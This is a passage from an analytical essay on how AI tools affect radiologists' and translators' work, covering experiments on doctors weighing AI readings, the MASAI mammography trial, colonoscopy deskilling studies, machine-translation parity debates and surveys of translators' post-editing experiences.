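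Demand for scans has grown faster than the workforce, and caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and many baby boomers have now turned 65. Issue Number One explains that fear of lawsuits also adds to demand, because an emergency doctor with no time for a full examination can protect against a missed diagnosis by ordering a scan, which a radiologist then has to read.

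Payment and liability rules also keep doctors reading scans, however accurate the machine is. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. In most countries the radiologist is legally responsible for the diagnosis (Aristidou, 2026, *Reconfiguring work*). Malpractice insurers also have reason for caution, because a faulty program can repeat its mistake on thousands of patients. Lawmakers could change the payment rule, and insurers might relax after a few good years. As long as the rules stand, full employment among radiologists is weak evidence that they read scans better than the machine.

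The tools have also saved less time than their makers hoped. Langlotz told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection programs can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which of the marked spots are real abnormalities. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an optimist about AI, says it gives him more decisions to make every day.

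Langlotz expects that to change. His 2025 analysis estimates how much time 15 uses of AI would save on each task within five years, and multiplies the effects. For instance, if software cleared half of all mammograms and drafted reports that made the rest 20 percent quicker to read, reading mammograms would take 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, of the present time. Across the whole job, he projects a 33 percent cut in hours, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Many of the inputs are his own guesses, because nobody has measured the effects.

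Langlotz concludes that growth in scanning will probably more than make up for the cut in work, but his own figures don't quite support that. If each scan took a third less work, the number of scans would have to rise by about 49 percent in five years to keep radiologists equally busy. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 41 percent every five years, and overall caseloads grew more slowly. Unfilled posts could absorb some of the difference, and Langlotz thinks his projection is towards the high end because hospitals will not adopt every tool. Still, his model allows for a smaller need for radiologists, which would make Ewell's falling payments more plausible than they look in today's job market.

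### What medical students did

Hinton's remark worried students, and some still expect his prediction to come true. *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty* (2026) reports that 32.1 percent of the Palestinian medical students surveyed agreed that AI would replace radiologists within their lifetime, and 40.0 percent thought it would reduce the number needed. These opinions don't show that students avoided the field because of AI. Radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties in the United States, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. One doctor who was in college when Hinton spoke went into radiology anyway, and wrote about the forecast in The New Republic as a second-year resident.

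The students who did choose radiology may get less practice reading scans, a problem that the forecast did not mention. Routine scans are the easiest to hand to a machine, but Aristidou points out that trainees have traditionally developed their judgment by reading them. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive work that a machine does reliably. But she warns that delegating a task safely requires understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong.

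## How well doctors check an AI's reading

Hospitals that use AI to read scans usually keep a doctor in charge, assuming the doctor will catch the program's mistakes and accept its correct readings. Researchers can test this by comparing how doctors read scans with and without an AI's opinion, or by deliberately giving them wrong opinions. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how well professionals oversee a machine that may be better than they are.

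### Why a good AI did not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, which included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results.

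The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the study used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

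The AI alone scored 0.85 for ranking scans (guessing scores 0.5), better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Most radiologists would have come closer to the specialists' opinion by copying the AI. Combining each radiologist's unaided judgment with the AI's prediction in the best possible way would have scored 0.88, so the two together could have done better than either alone.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their average accuracy did not change significantly, and they took about 4 percent longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4 percent. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent when they could see its predictions.

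On average, the gains and losses from using the AI cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

The harm is puzzling, because extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly. To explain it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

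log odds with the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without the AI)

Someone who correctly combined the AI's opinion with their own would have b = 1 and d = 1. The radiologists' estimated values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave their own opinion nearly its full weight but clearly underused the AI's, giving it about a quarter. Evidence from the AI that should have quadrupled their estimate of the odds of disease raised it by a factor of only about 1.4 (4 to the power 0.26).

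Underuse alone would only have made the AI less helpful, because a doctor who adjusts an estimate too little still adjusts it in the right direction. According to the model, the harm came from treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a doctor who sees a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 60 percent, while the AI puts it at 30. Since 30 is well above 10, the doctor may count the AI's figure as further evidence of disease and raise the estimate. But the AI gave the same shadow less weight than the doctor did, which could well be a reason to lower the estimate.

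The researchers calculated that a radiologist who overlooked this overlap would revise their judgment in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments. The AI did make radiologists less accurate in those assessments, as the researchers' model predicts.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. They conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI".

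That advice depends on the errors radiologists make when they combine the evidence. Without those errors, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help. The experiment doesn't show whether training or long experience with one program would correct them. The participants had read about CheXpert's accuracy and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16 percent thought it inaccurate, so distrust is not an obvious explanation. CheXpert dates from 2019, and radiologists who gave a better program the same small weight would lose more of its potential benefit.

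### Which radiologists gained

About half the radiologists (48 percent) did improve with the AI's help. If hospitals could identify these radiologists in advance, they could offer the AI only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict who would benefit, using data from 140 participants in the same experiment and all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions.

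Error was the distance between the probability a radiologist gave and the correct value, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI reduced the error by 1.4 points for the radiologist who gained most and increased it by 1.3 points for the one who lost most. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not predict who would gain.

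Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI help than stronger ones. Yu and colleagues found a strong association between lower skill and greater improvement when they measured both on the same scans, but it disappeared when they used separate scans for each. With the same scans, a radiologist who happens to read some badly without the AI will look weak, and will then seem to improve with the AI even if it contributed nothing.

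The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the correct value, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by 16.8 points. Only 371 assessments fell in the second group, compared with 176,130 in the first. Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. A good overseer would have rejected the extreme mistakes, but Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

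In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (November 2026) reanalyzed data from all 227 radiologists and found a possible way to identify who will gain from AI. The paper measured how well each radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is 90 percent sure on average and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated by this measure. Better calibrated radiologists gained more from the AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration.

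Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI help, which makes sense because a doctor who knows how often they are wrong has a better idea of when to give way. But the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in calibration went with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, when the average radiologist's unaided error rate was 9.9 percent. The effect was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or looked only at 140 radiologists meant to match the group Yu and colleagues had studied.

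Martin found that average accuracy rose from 90.1 to 90.6 percent with the AI. His result differs from Agarwal and colleagues' partly because he counted yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, many of them rare, while they focused on probabilities for two common ones. The gain is small given that the AI ranked scans better than three-quarters of the people using it.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

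In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues at the University Hospital of Cologne and elsewhere tested the opposite failing, automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks. The radiologists were given suggestions and falsely told that these came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

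| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers resisted it more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. All three groups departed from correct suggestions about equally often, in 18 to 20 percent of cases, so the experienced readers seem to have been better at telling when to disagree, not just more willing to.

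The gap between the two columns exaggerates the harm done by wrong suggestions. Readers probably did better with a correct suggestion than they would have alone, and they would have misjudged some of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion even without it. The published summary gives no results for reading without the supposed AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is an AI's advice, not how they use a real product. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which could bias the result in either direction. Frequent errors give readers more bad advice to follow but also more reason to be suspicious. Radiologists might be less prepared for errors from a program that was wrong on only one scan in a hundred.

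*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), both with and without an AI's marks. On the scans where the AI had marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

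The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest they are not. Experts may find it easier to dismiss a mark on a particular spot, which they can inspect, than a grade for the whole image. In both experiments, experience helped people reject bad advice, while Yu and colleagues found that it did not predict who would gain from an AI overall. These results are compatible because people who reject bad advice well may also reject good advice.

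Radiologists can both underuse an AI and show automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight on average, while Dratsch and colleagues found that they gave some weight to wrong suggestions. In both cases, their main difficulty was knowing which advice to trust. Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce underuse but make them follow more of its errors, and warning them about automation bias would do the reverse.

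### Disagreements in working hospitals

Experiments last hours or weeks, but hospital doctors use the same program for years and can develop routines for handling disagreements with it. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed such routines in three departments of a large American hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. Their 2022 paper, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, reports that the tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgment without giving reasons, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain.

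Of the three departments using AI, only one had radiologists who regularly took its results into account in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning a result by working out how it might relate to what they knew and had seen. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, so the AI mostly added uncertainty and its results did not enter their final decisions.

More recent evidence covers many more doctors but reveals less about their reasoning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time when it reported no clot and 84 percent of the time when it reported one. The share of flagged clots they rejected fell from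 30 percent at first to 12 percent by the second year.

That fall has at least two possible explanations. The radiologists may have underused the AI at first and then learned from experience that it was usually right. Or they may have started checking less carefully, especially since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Agreement rates can't distinguish learning from deference, because they don't show who was right when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

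Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in how many patients died, which is evidence against a large loss of quality. But deaths are an imprecise measure of reading errors, since many things besides the scan determine whether a patient survives. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients or scans were very different, some of them must have trusted the AI too much or too little. Having specialists later check a sample of the disagreements would show which radiologists came closest to the right amount of trust.

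### A trial that divided the work

If doctors are poor at weighing an AI's opinion scan by scan, a hospital can use the AI to decide where they should focus. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for broadly this kind of division of labour. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they challenge the prevailing view that AI should mainly assist a human reader.

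A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested one way to divide the work between an AI and radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked suspicious spots on the image.

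The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual two readers. In earlier results, summarised in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the AI-supported group needed 44 percent less reading and had 29 percent more cancers detected, without more false alarms. The reduction in reading is close to the maximum of 50 percent, which would require a single reader for every mammogram.

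Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved, because some may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed, and others grew later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results in January 2026:

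| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI reduces later diagnoses, although ecancer presents that as a finding. The researchers had set out to show that the new system was not more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they narrowly did. The share of cancers found at screening rose by a statistically significant amount, but part of the increase could come from finding slow-growing cancers that would not have appeared between screenings anyway.

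Even so, this is strong evidence that one radiologist with this AI can safely replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It also comes from real patients, with cancers that doctors later confirmed, while the chest X-ray experiment relied on expert opinion about old cases.

MASAI compared two whole systems, so it does not show that radiologists are good at checking the AI. Its results don't show how often a radiologist found a cancer in a mammogram that the AI had scored low, or dismissed one that it had marked correctly. The trial also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show complementarity. Its success may be due more to the AI's sorting of mammograms than to the doctors' use of its marks. Simply showing radiologists an AI's output has a weaker record in breast imaging. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* pooled studies of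 three-dimensional mammograms and found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior readers.

The design limits the damage from both failings. If a radiologist ignores the AI's marks, the mammograms it scored as riskiest still automatically go to a second reader. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist still looks at the image, though the low score may make that radiologist less watchful.

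### What happens when the AI is switched off

Regular use of a machine might also weaken the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

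Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

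The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), with a plausible range for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping, and another in which readers found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. This would be a change in attention more than a loss of knowledge, since doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, especially while still doing about half of their examinations without AI.

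The study has serious weaknesses, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers it important that the researchers did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Zhou also suspects that the two groups of patients differed in ways the statistical adjustment did not capture.

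The results with the AI switched on give some support to that suspicion. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than they had done unaided before it arrived. A pooled analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites found that such tools raise the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent, so doctors who had merely come to rely on the AI should have done well while they had it. If the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time, the rate would be lower both with and without the AI. A real decline in attention could also have contributed to the lower rates.

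The practical harm is uncertain too. The doctors found 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. Any growths they missed were probably small ones, which matter less.

A longer study in Japan suggests the opposite. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, detection rates kept improving over the three years even when doctors worked without AI, especially among the best performers. Three years is a much better test of skill loss than three months, although these doctors also kept practising without AI.

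The letter also points out that, in the same data, doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that doctors using AI overlook dangerous growths because the AI distracts them by highlighting trivial ones. If so, the detection rate would be a misleading measure of whether AI helps, because it counts tiny and large adenomas equally. But invasive cancers are usually hard to miss, and the hospital did not randomly assign individual patients, so the difference may partly reflect which patients went to which room. A randomised trial that counted large growths separately could settle the matter.

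## How translators moved from disputing machine quality to correcting machine output

Disputes over translation quality are hard to settle because most sentences have several acceptable translations and good judges differ over which is best. Translation has no equivalent of the later diagnosis that may show whether a radiologist or a program read a scan correctly. Researchers therefore argued for years over whether machines had caught up with professional translators. Meanwhile, agencies began sending translators machine drafts to correct, and for many translators that is now a large part of the job.

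### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Machine translation improved greatly around 2016, when developers switched to neural networks, and they soon began comparing their systems with people. Google said its new system was bridging the gap between human and machine translation. In March 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, and significantly better than non-professionals recruited online.

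The test used news articles from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time. The team counted the result as human parity if the difference between the machine's scores and the professionals' scores was not statistically significant. That definition favours the machine, because careless judges or a small sample can hide a real difference.

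### What the critics changed

Within months, two groups of researchers repeated the comparison under different conditions. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked raters to choose between a human and a machine translation, judging how well each conveyed the meaning and how naturally it read. The raters favoured the human translation more strongly when judging whole documents than when judging isolated sentences.

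Läubli and colleagues explain that machines had become so good that the errors separating better translations from worse ones were hard or impossible to see within one sentence. For instance, Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a system that translates one sentence at a time may turn "she" into "he" halfway through an article, even though each sentence reads well on its own.

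*Attaining the Unattainable?*, by Toral, Castilho and colleagues, also objected to the choice of texts and judges. Some of the "Chinese" articles were translations from English. Such texts tend to be simpler and closer to English, which makes them easier to translate back. Using only articles originally written in Chinese, the paper found evidence that the machine had not reached parity. It also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations.

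Members of both groups then jointly published *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which advised evaluators to use professional translators as judges, show them whole documents, and choose texts originally written in the source language. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators with access to the full document marked every error in the output of leading systems. They clearly preferred human translations and ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers whose scores had decided the competition.

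The objections were sound, because each corrected for a test condition that made the machine look better than it would to a reader. People read articles rather than isolated sentences, and they mostly need translations of texts originally written in the foreign language. The critics were mainly academic researchers, whose jobs did not depend on the result. Their findings still helped translators defend their jurisdiction, since using professionals as judges confirmed that the profession decides what counts as a good translation.

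In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral applied similar conditions to three claims from the 2019 competition, rather than demanding stronger proof this time. He rejected most of the claims but accepted that a system had reached parity from English into German. The competition's organisers later adopted most of the critics' conditions, and machines began to win under them too.

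### Where machine translation stands

For the 2025 round, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used whole documents that people had written in the source language. For most language pairs, paid annotators marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that included one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs. The table shows some of the average scores, which are comparable only within a row because each pair had its own judges:

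| Languages | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Human translators kept a clear lead over machines in Icelandic and Estonian, which have few speakers and so little text to train on. But they also led in Japanese, which has far more training text than Bhojpuri, a South Asian language. Gemini narrowly beat the human translation into Bhojpuri. The Maasai result means little because both the best system and the human translation scored below 10.

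Kocmi and colleagues caution that their human translations came from professionals but did not go through the revision that a sworn translation or a published book receives. The results therefore show that machines overtook ordinary professional work, but not that they surpass the best translators working with enough time and a second reader.

Transcribed speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Surprisingly, fiction scored highest, but this is weak evidence about literature in general because the English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan website. The organisers had also selected difficult passages of news, speech and social media, but had too little fiction to do the same. Judges who count errors may also give a high score to error-free prose that has lost the author's voice.

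One researcher with translation experience tried to correct for this by rereading 40 of the Serbian documents and marking unusually idiomatic passages as well as errors. A middle-ranked system had the largest share of idiomatic wording, at 5.7 percent, ahead of the human translation at about 4.2 percent and Gemini at about 3.5. Gemini still made clearly fewer errors than the human translator. This is one person's judgment of one language, but it counts against the idea that translators can safely redefine their core skill as idiomatic writing.

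In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) draw too broad a conclusion from earlier rounds, that human translation is no longer the best available. In the tests they examined, where annotators classified every error, human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19 and 87 percent of the human translators' passages contained at least one error. But in the 2025 round, which used the same method for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, human translation came first in both, though two systems were statistically level with it in Korean.

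In 2026 people appeared to do better still. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the human scores from that year's round and found that translations people had made from scratch ranked first of 44 entries. However, people had translated only six of the 16 language pairs, so their rank is not strictly comparable with that of systems that covered more. Kanojia and colleagues had also entered their own machine translations, which scored 5.7 points below the from-scratch human translations and 5.9 below the six strongest systems. This suggests that people and the best systems were about level, though the two comparisons cover different passages and languages.

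Speech may explain part of the human result. Human translations from scratch scored about the same on spoken material (83.4) as on everything else (83.8), while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents with a video or screenshot and 88.6 on plain text. A translator's doubts about the machine may therefore be justified for subtitling an Icelandic interview but not for translating a Russian news report.

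The competition's organisers used to score systems automatically by comparing their output with a human reference translation. For the 2026 task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) told participants that any references would instead be machine output that people had post-edited or that software had selected and reviewed.

### How post-editing works and how agencies pay for it

A post-editor starts from a machine's draft instead of a blank page. A typical job has four steps:

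1. The client or agency runs the text through a translation system and loads the result into a program that splits it into segments, usually sentences. The source and the draft appear side by side.
2. The translator reads each segment in both languages, then accepts the draft, corrects it, or deletes it and starts again.
3. The translator reads the whole text through to make names, terms and tone consistent.
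4. Sometimes a second person revises the result before delivery.

Clients may ask for light post-editing, which aims only at an accurate and understandable text, or full post-editing, which aims at the quality of a good human translation.

Agencies commonly pay translators by the word, and pay less per word for post-editing because they expect it to be faster. Others pay by the hour or by how much of the machine draft the translator changed. If an agency pays 60 percent of its usual per-word rate, the translator has to work about 1.7 times as fast to earn the same amount per hour. That may be easy with a good draft, but a bad one may take longer to repair than a fresh translation would have taken, and the translator would then be paid less for more work.

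Many translators object more to these arrangements than to the technology. *Technology adoption among Danish translators* (Flanagan, Dam Jensen and colleagues, 2025) summarises Lucas Vieira's analysis of translators' blogs and forum posts. He found that translators disliked the technology's limitations, how agencies billed for it, its possible effect on pay and clients' use of it to cut costs, but did not fear the technology itself.

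Translators' habits support this reading. Flanagan and colleagues cite a European industry survey in which 69 percent of independent professionals used machine translation on their own initiative in 2025, up from 58 percent a year earlier. They also cite Michael Farrell's 2022 survey of 446 translators, in which about 70 percent used machine translation, but fewer than one in five of those used it mainly for traditional post-editing. Most preferred to consult it like a dictionary, draw inspiration from it or use it within their usual software.

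Another study compared translators at the European Commission with translators at a British company. The Commission's translators used machine translation more often and found it more useful. Those at the company all said the technology was inevitable and translators had to use it.

### From author to corrector

A translator working from scratch chooses the structure, tone and wording of the first draft, while a post-editor starts with a machine's draft and decides what is bad enough to change. Some translators therefore do not consider post-editing to be translation. Asked in 2024 what AI might take from them, a few dozen translators in the United States most often mentioned creativity, followed by producing the first draft.

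*Translator Work-Related Quality of Life report published* (Sakamoto, 2026) gives the results of a 2024 survey of 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a British professional body. They were fairly satisfied overall and scored higher than British academic staff on most aspects of working life. But their average scores for control at work, career success and sustainability, and the usefulness of machine translation were all below neutral.

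The translators who did more post-editing were more engaged with it and enjoyed it more. They also reported less control at work, weaker professional networks, lower wellbeing and less satisfaction with translation as a whole, and said their pay was less fair. Sakamoto concludes that post-editing harms translators' working lives. The survey cannot establish this, because translators with poor clients or too little work may have to accept more post-editing. Similarly, doing more post-editing may not be what makes translators enjoy it, since people who like a task are more likely to take it on.

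Sixty-six percent of the British respondents expected to stay in the profession for at least five years, and their experience of post-editing did not predict whether they expected to stay. But some said in written comments that they were seriously thinking of leaving because AI had left them with too little work. The shortage of work seems to matter more to these translators than the change in what the work involves.

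*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association at the end of 2025. When asked how they felt about AI in their profession, 44 percent reported mixed feelings, more than a quarter were positive, just over a fifth were negative, and 4 percent had no strong feeling either way. Most agreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many said they had lost work.

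Of those who answered, 29.4 percent said AI had led them to think about leaving, 52.8 percent were not thinking of it, and the rest were undecided. Of roughly 2,750 members, 499 started the questionnaire and only 175 finished it, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented. Nearly all respondents were certified translators, a title that Quebec law reserves for members of the profession. As Abbott would have expected, the title has not kept machines out of their work.

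Translators' view of themselves may depend as much on how they use AI as on how often. In *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2025) interviewed 41 translators, 39 of them Chinese, and analysed 268 questionnaires from translators who used generative AI such as ChatGPT. They expected translators who gave AI routine tasks, such as looking things up, to see it as an assistant. They expected those who gave it creative or evaluative tasks to come to see it as a collaborator or mentor, and to feel less professional.

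The survey results supported the concern about overreliance on AI, especially for tasks that require expertise. However, Mao and Zheng excluded 84 people who did not use generative AI, so their sample leaves out many of generative AI's strongest opponents. They also used a 10 percent threshold for statistical significance, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. Because everyone answered only once, the survey cannot show whether reliance on AI weakened people's professional identity or people with a weak professional identity relied on AI more.

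In the same survey, 79 percent said that knowing how to use generative AI was integral to a translator's competence. This is an unusually concrete example of redefinition because it adds a skill that can be taught and tested. In Quebec, too, translators most often tried to protect their careers by specialising and taking further training. Many also broadened their services or tried to teach clients the value of human translation.

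Others redefine the correcting itself. Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano (2026), in *You Sneak the Human Back in*, interviewed 110 professionally trained translators across Europe and describe four ways in which they reclaim authorship:

- They work closely with clients to fit a text to its culture and purpose.
- They use the machine as a partner in writing, adding to its output instead of only correcting it.
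- They turn post-editing, which many dismiss as drudgery, into a chance to interpret and rewrite.
- They share creative and ethical strategies in professional communities.

Giustini and colleagues argue that these practices let machine translation complement the translator's judgment. That is true when a translator rewrites a draft to suit a particular client, because the translator adds knowledge that the machine lacks. But interviews about how translators understand their work can't establish how good the resulting texts are. A translator who quietly adds human touches may be improving a flat draft or replacing adequate wording with a personal preference, and a client who pays for a quick correction has reason to care about the difference.

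Danish translators describe making the same choice more cautiously. Flanagan and colleagues surveyed 79 certified professionals in October 2023. Many adopted tools selectively, depending on what clients demanded, how confidential the text was and how well the tool fitted their idea of the profession. Many also worried that post-editing would reduce their creative satisfaction and control. These are early reactions to generative AI, since the survey came less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

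### Literary translators

Literary translators have stronger reasons than commercial translators to resist post-editing. A commercial translation can be good without a recognisable personal style, but publishers often print a literary translator's name, and many countries treat the translation as the translator's own creative work. Mao and Zheng cite earlier studies in which literary translators warned that AI could undermine the artistry of their work and the legitimacy of their profession.

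Guerberof-Arenas and Toral Ruiz (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, compared three versions of a Kurt Vonnegut short story in Catalan and Dutch: a machine translation, a post-edited machine translation and a translation made without a machine. Reviewers rated the unaided translation most creative, the post-edited version next and the machine translation last. Post-editors improved the machine's draft but stayed closer to its literal solutions than translators who had never seen it. This is a serious objection to post-editing for literary translators, because it applies even when a skilled post-editor removes every outright mistake.

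The Vonnegut experiment used a system from before ChatGPT, and current models write much more idiomatically, so the gap may now be smaller. The high WMT scores for fiction don't show that it is, because the judges were looking for errors. A fair test would be to repeat the experiment with a current model and ask readers which version they would rather keep reading.

Film and television translators take a more conditional position, although much of their material is also fiction. The *Machine Translation Manifesto* (2022) from AVTE, a European federation of audiovisual translators, lists factors that determine the quality of machine output. One is the type of text, since a high-fantasy drama needs creative translation while a recipe follows recognisable patterns. Others are whether the system has good training data for the subject and whether it translates directly or through a third language,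 usually English. This position is easier to test than a general claim that art needs a human, because translators can check each condition for a particular job.

### How well post-editors catch errors

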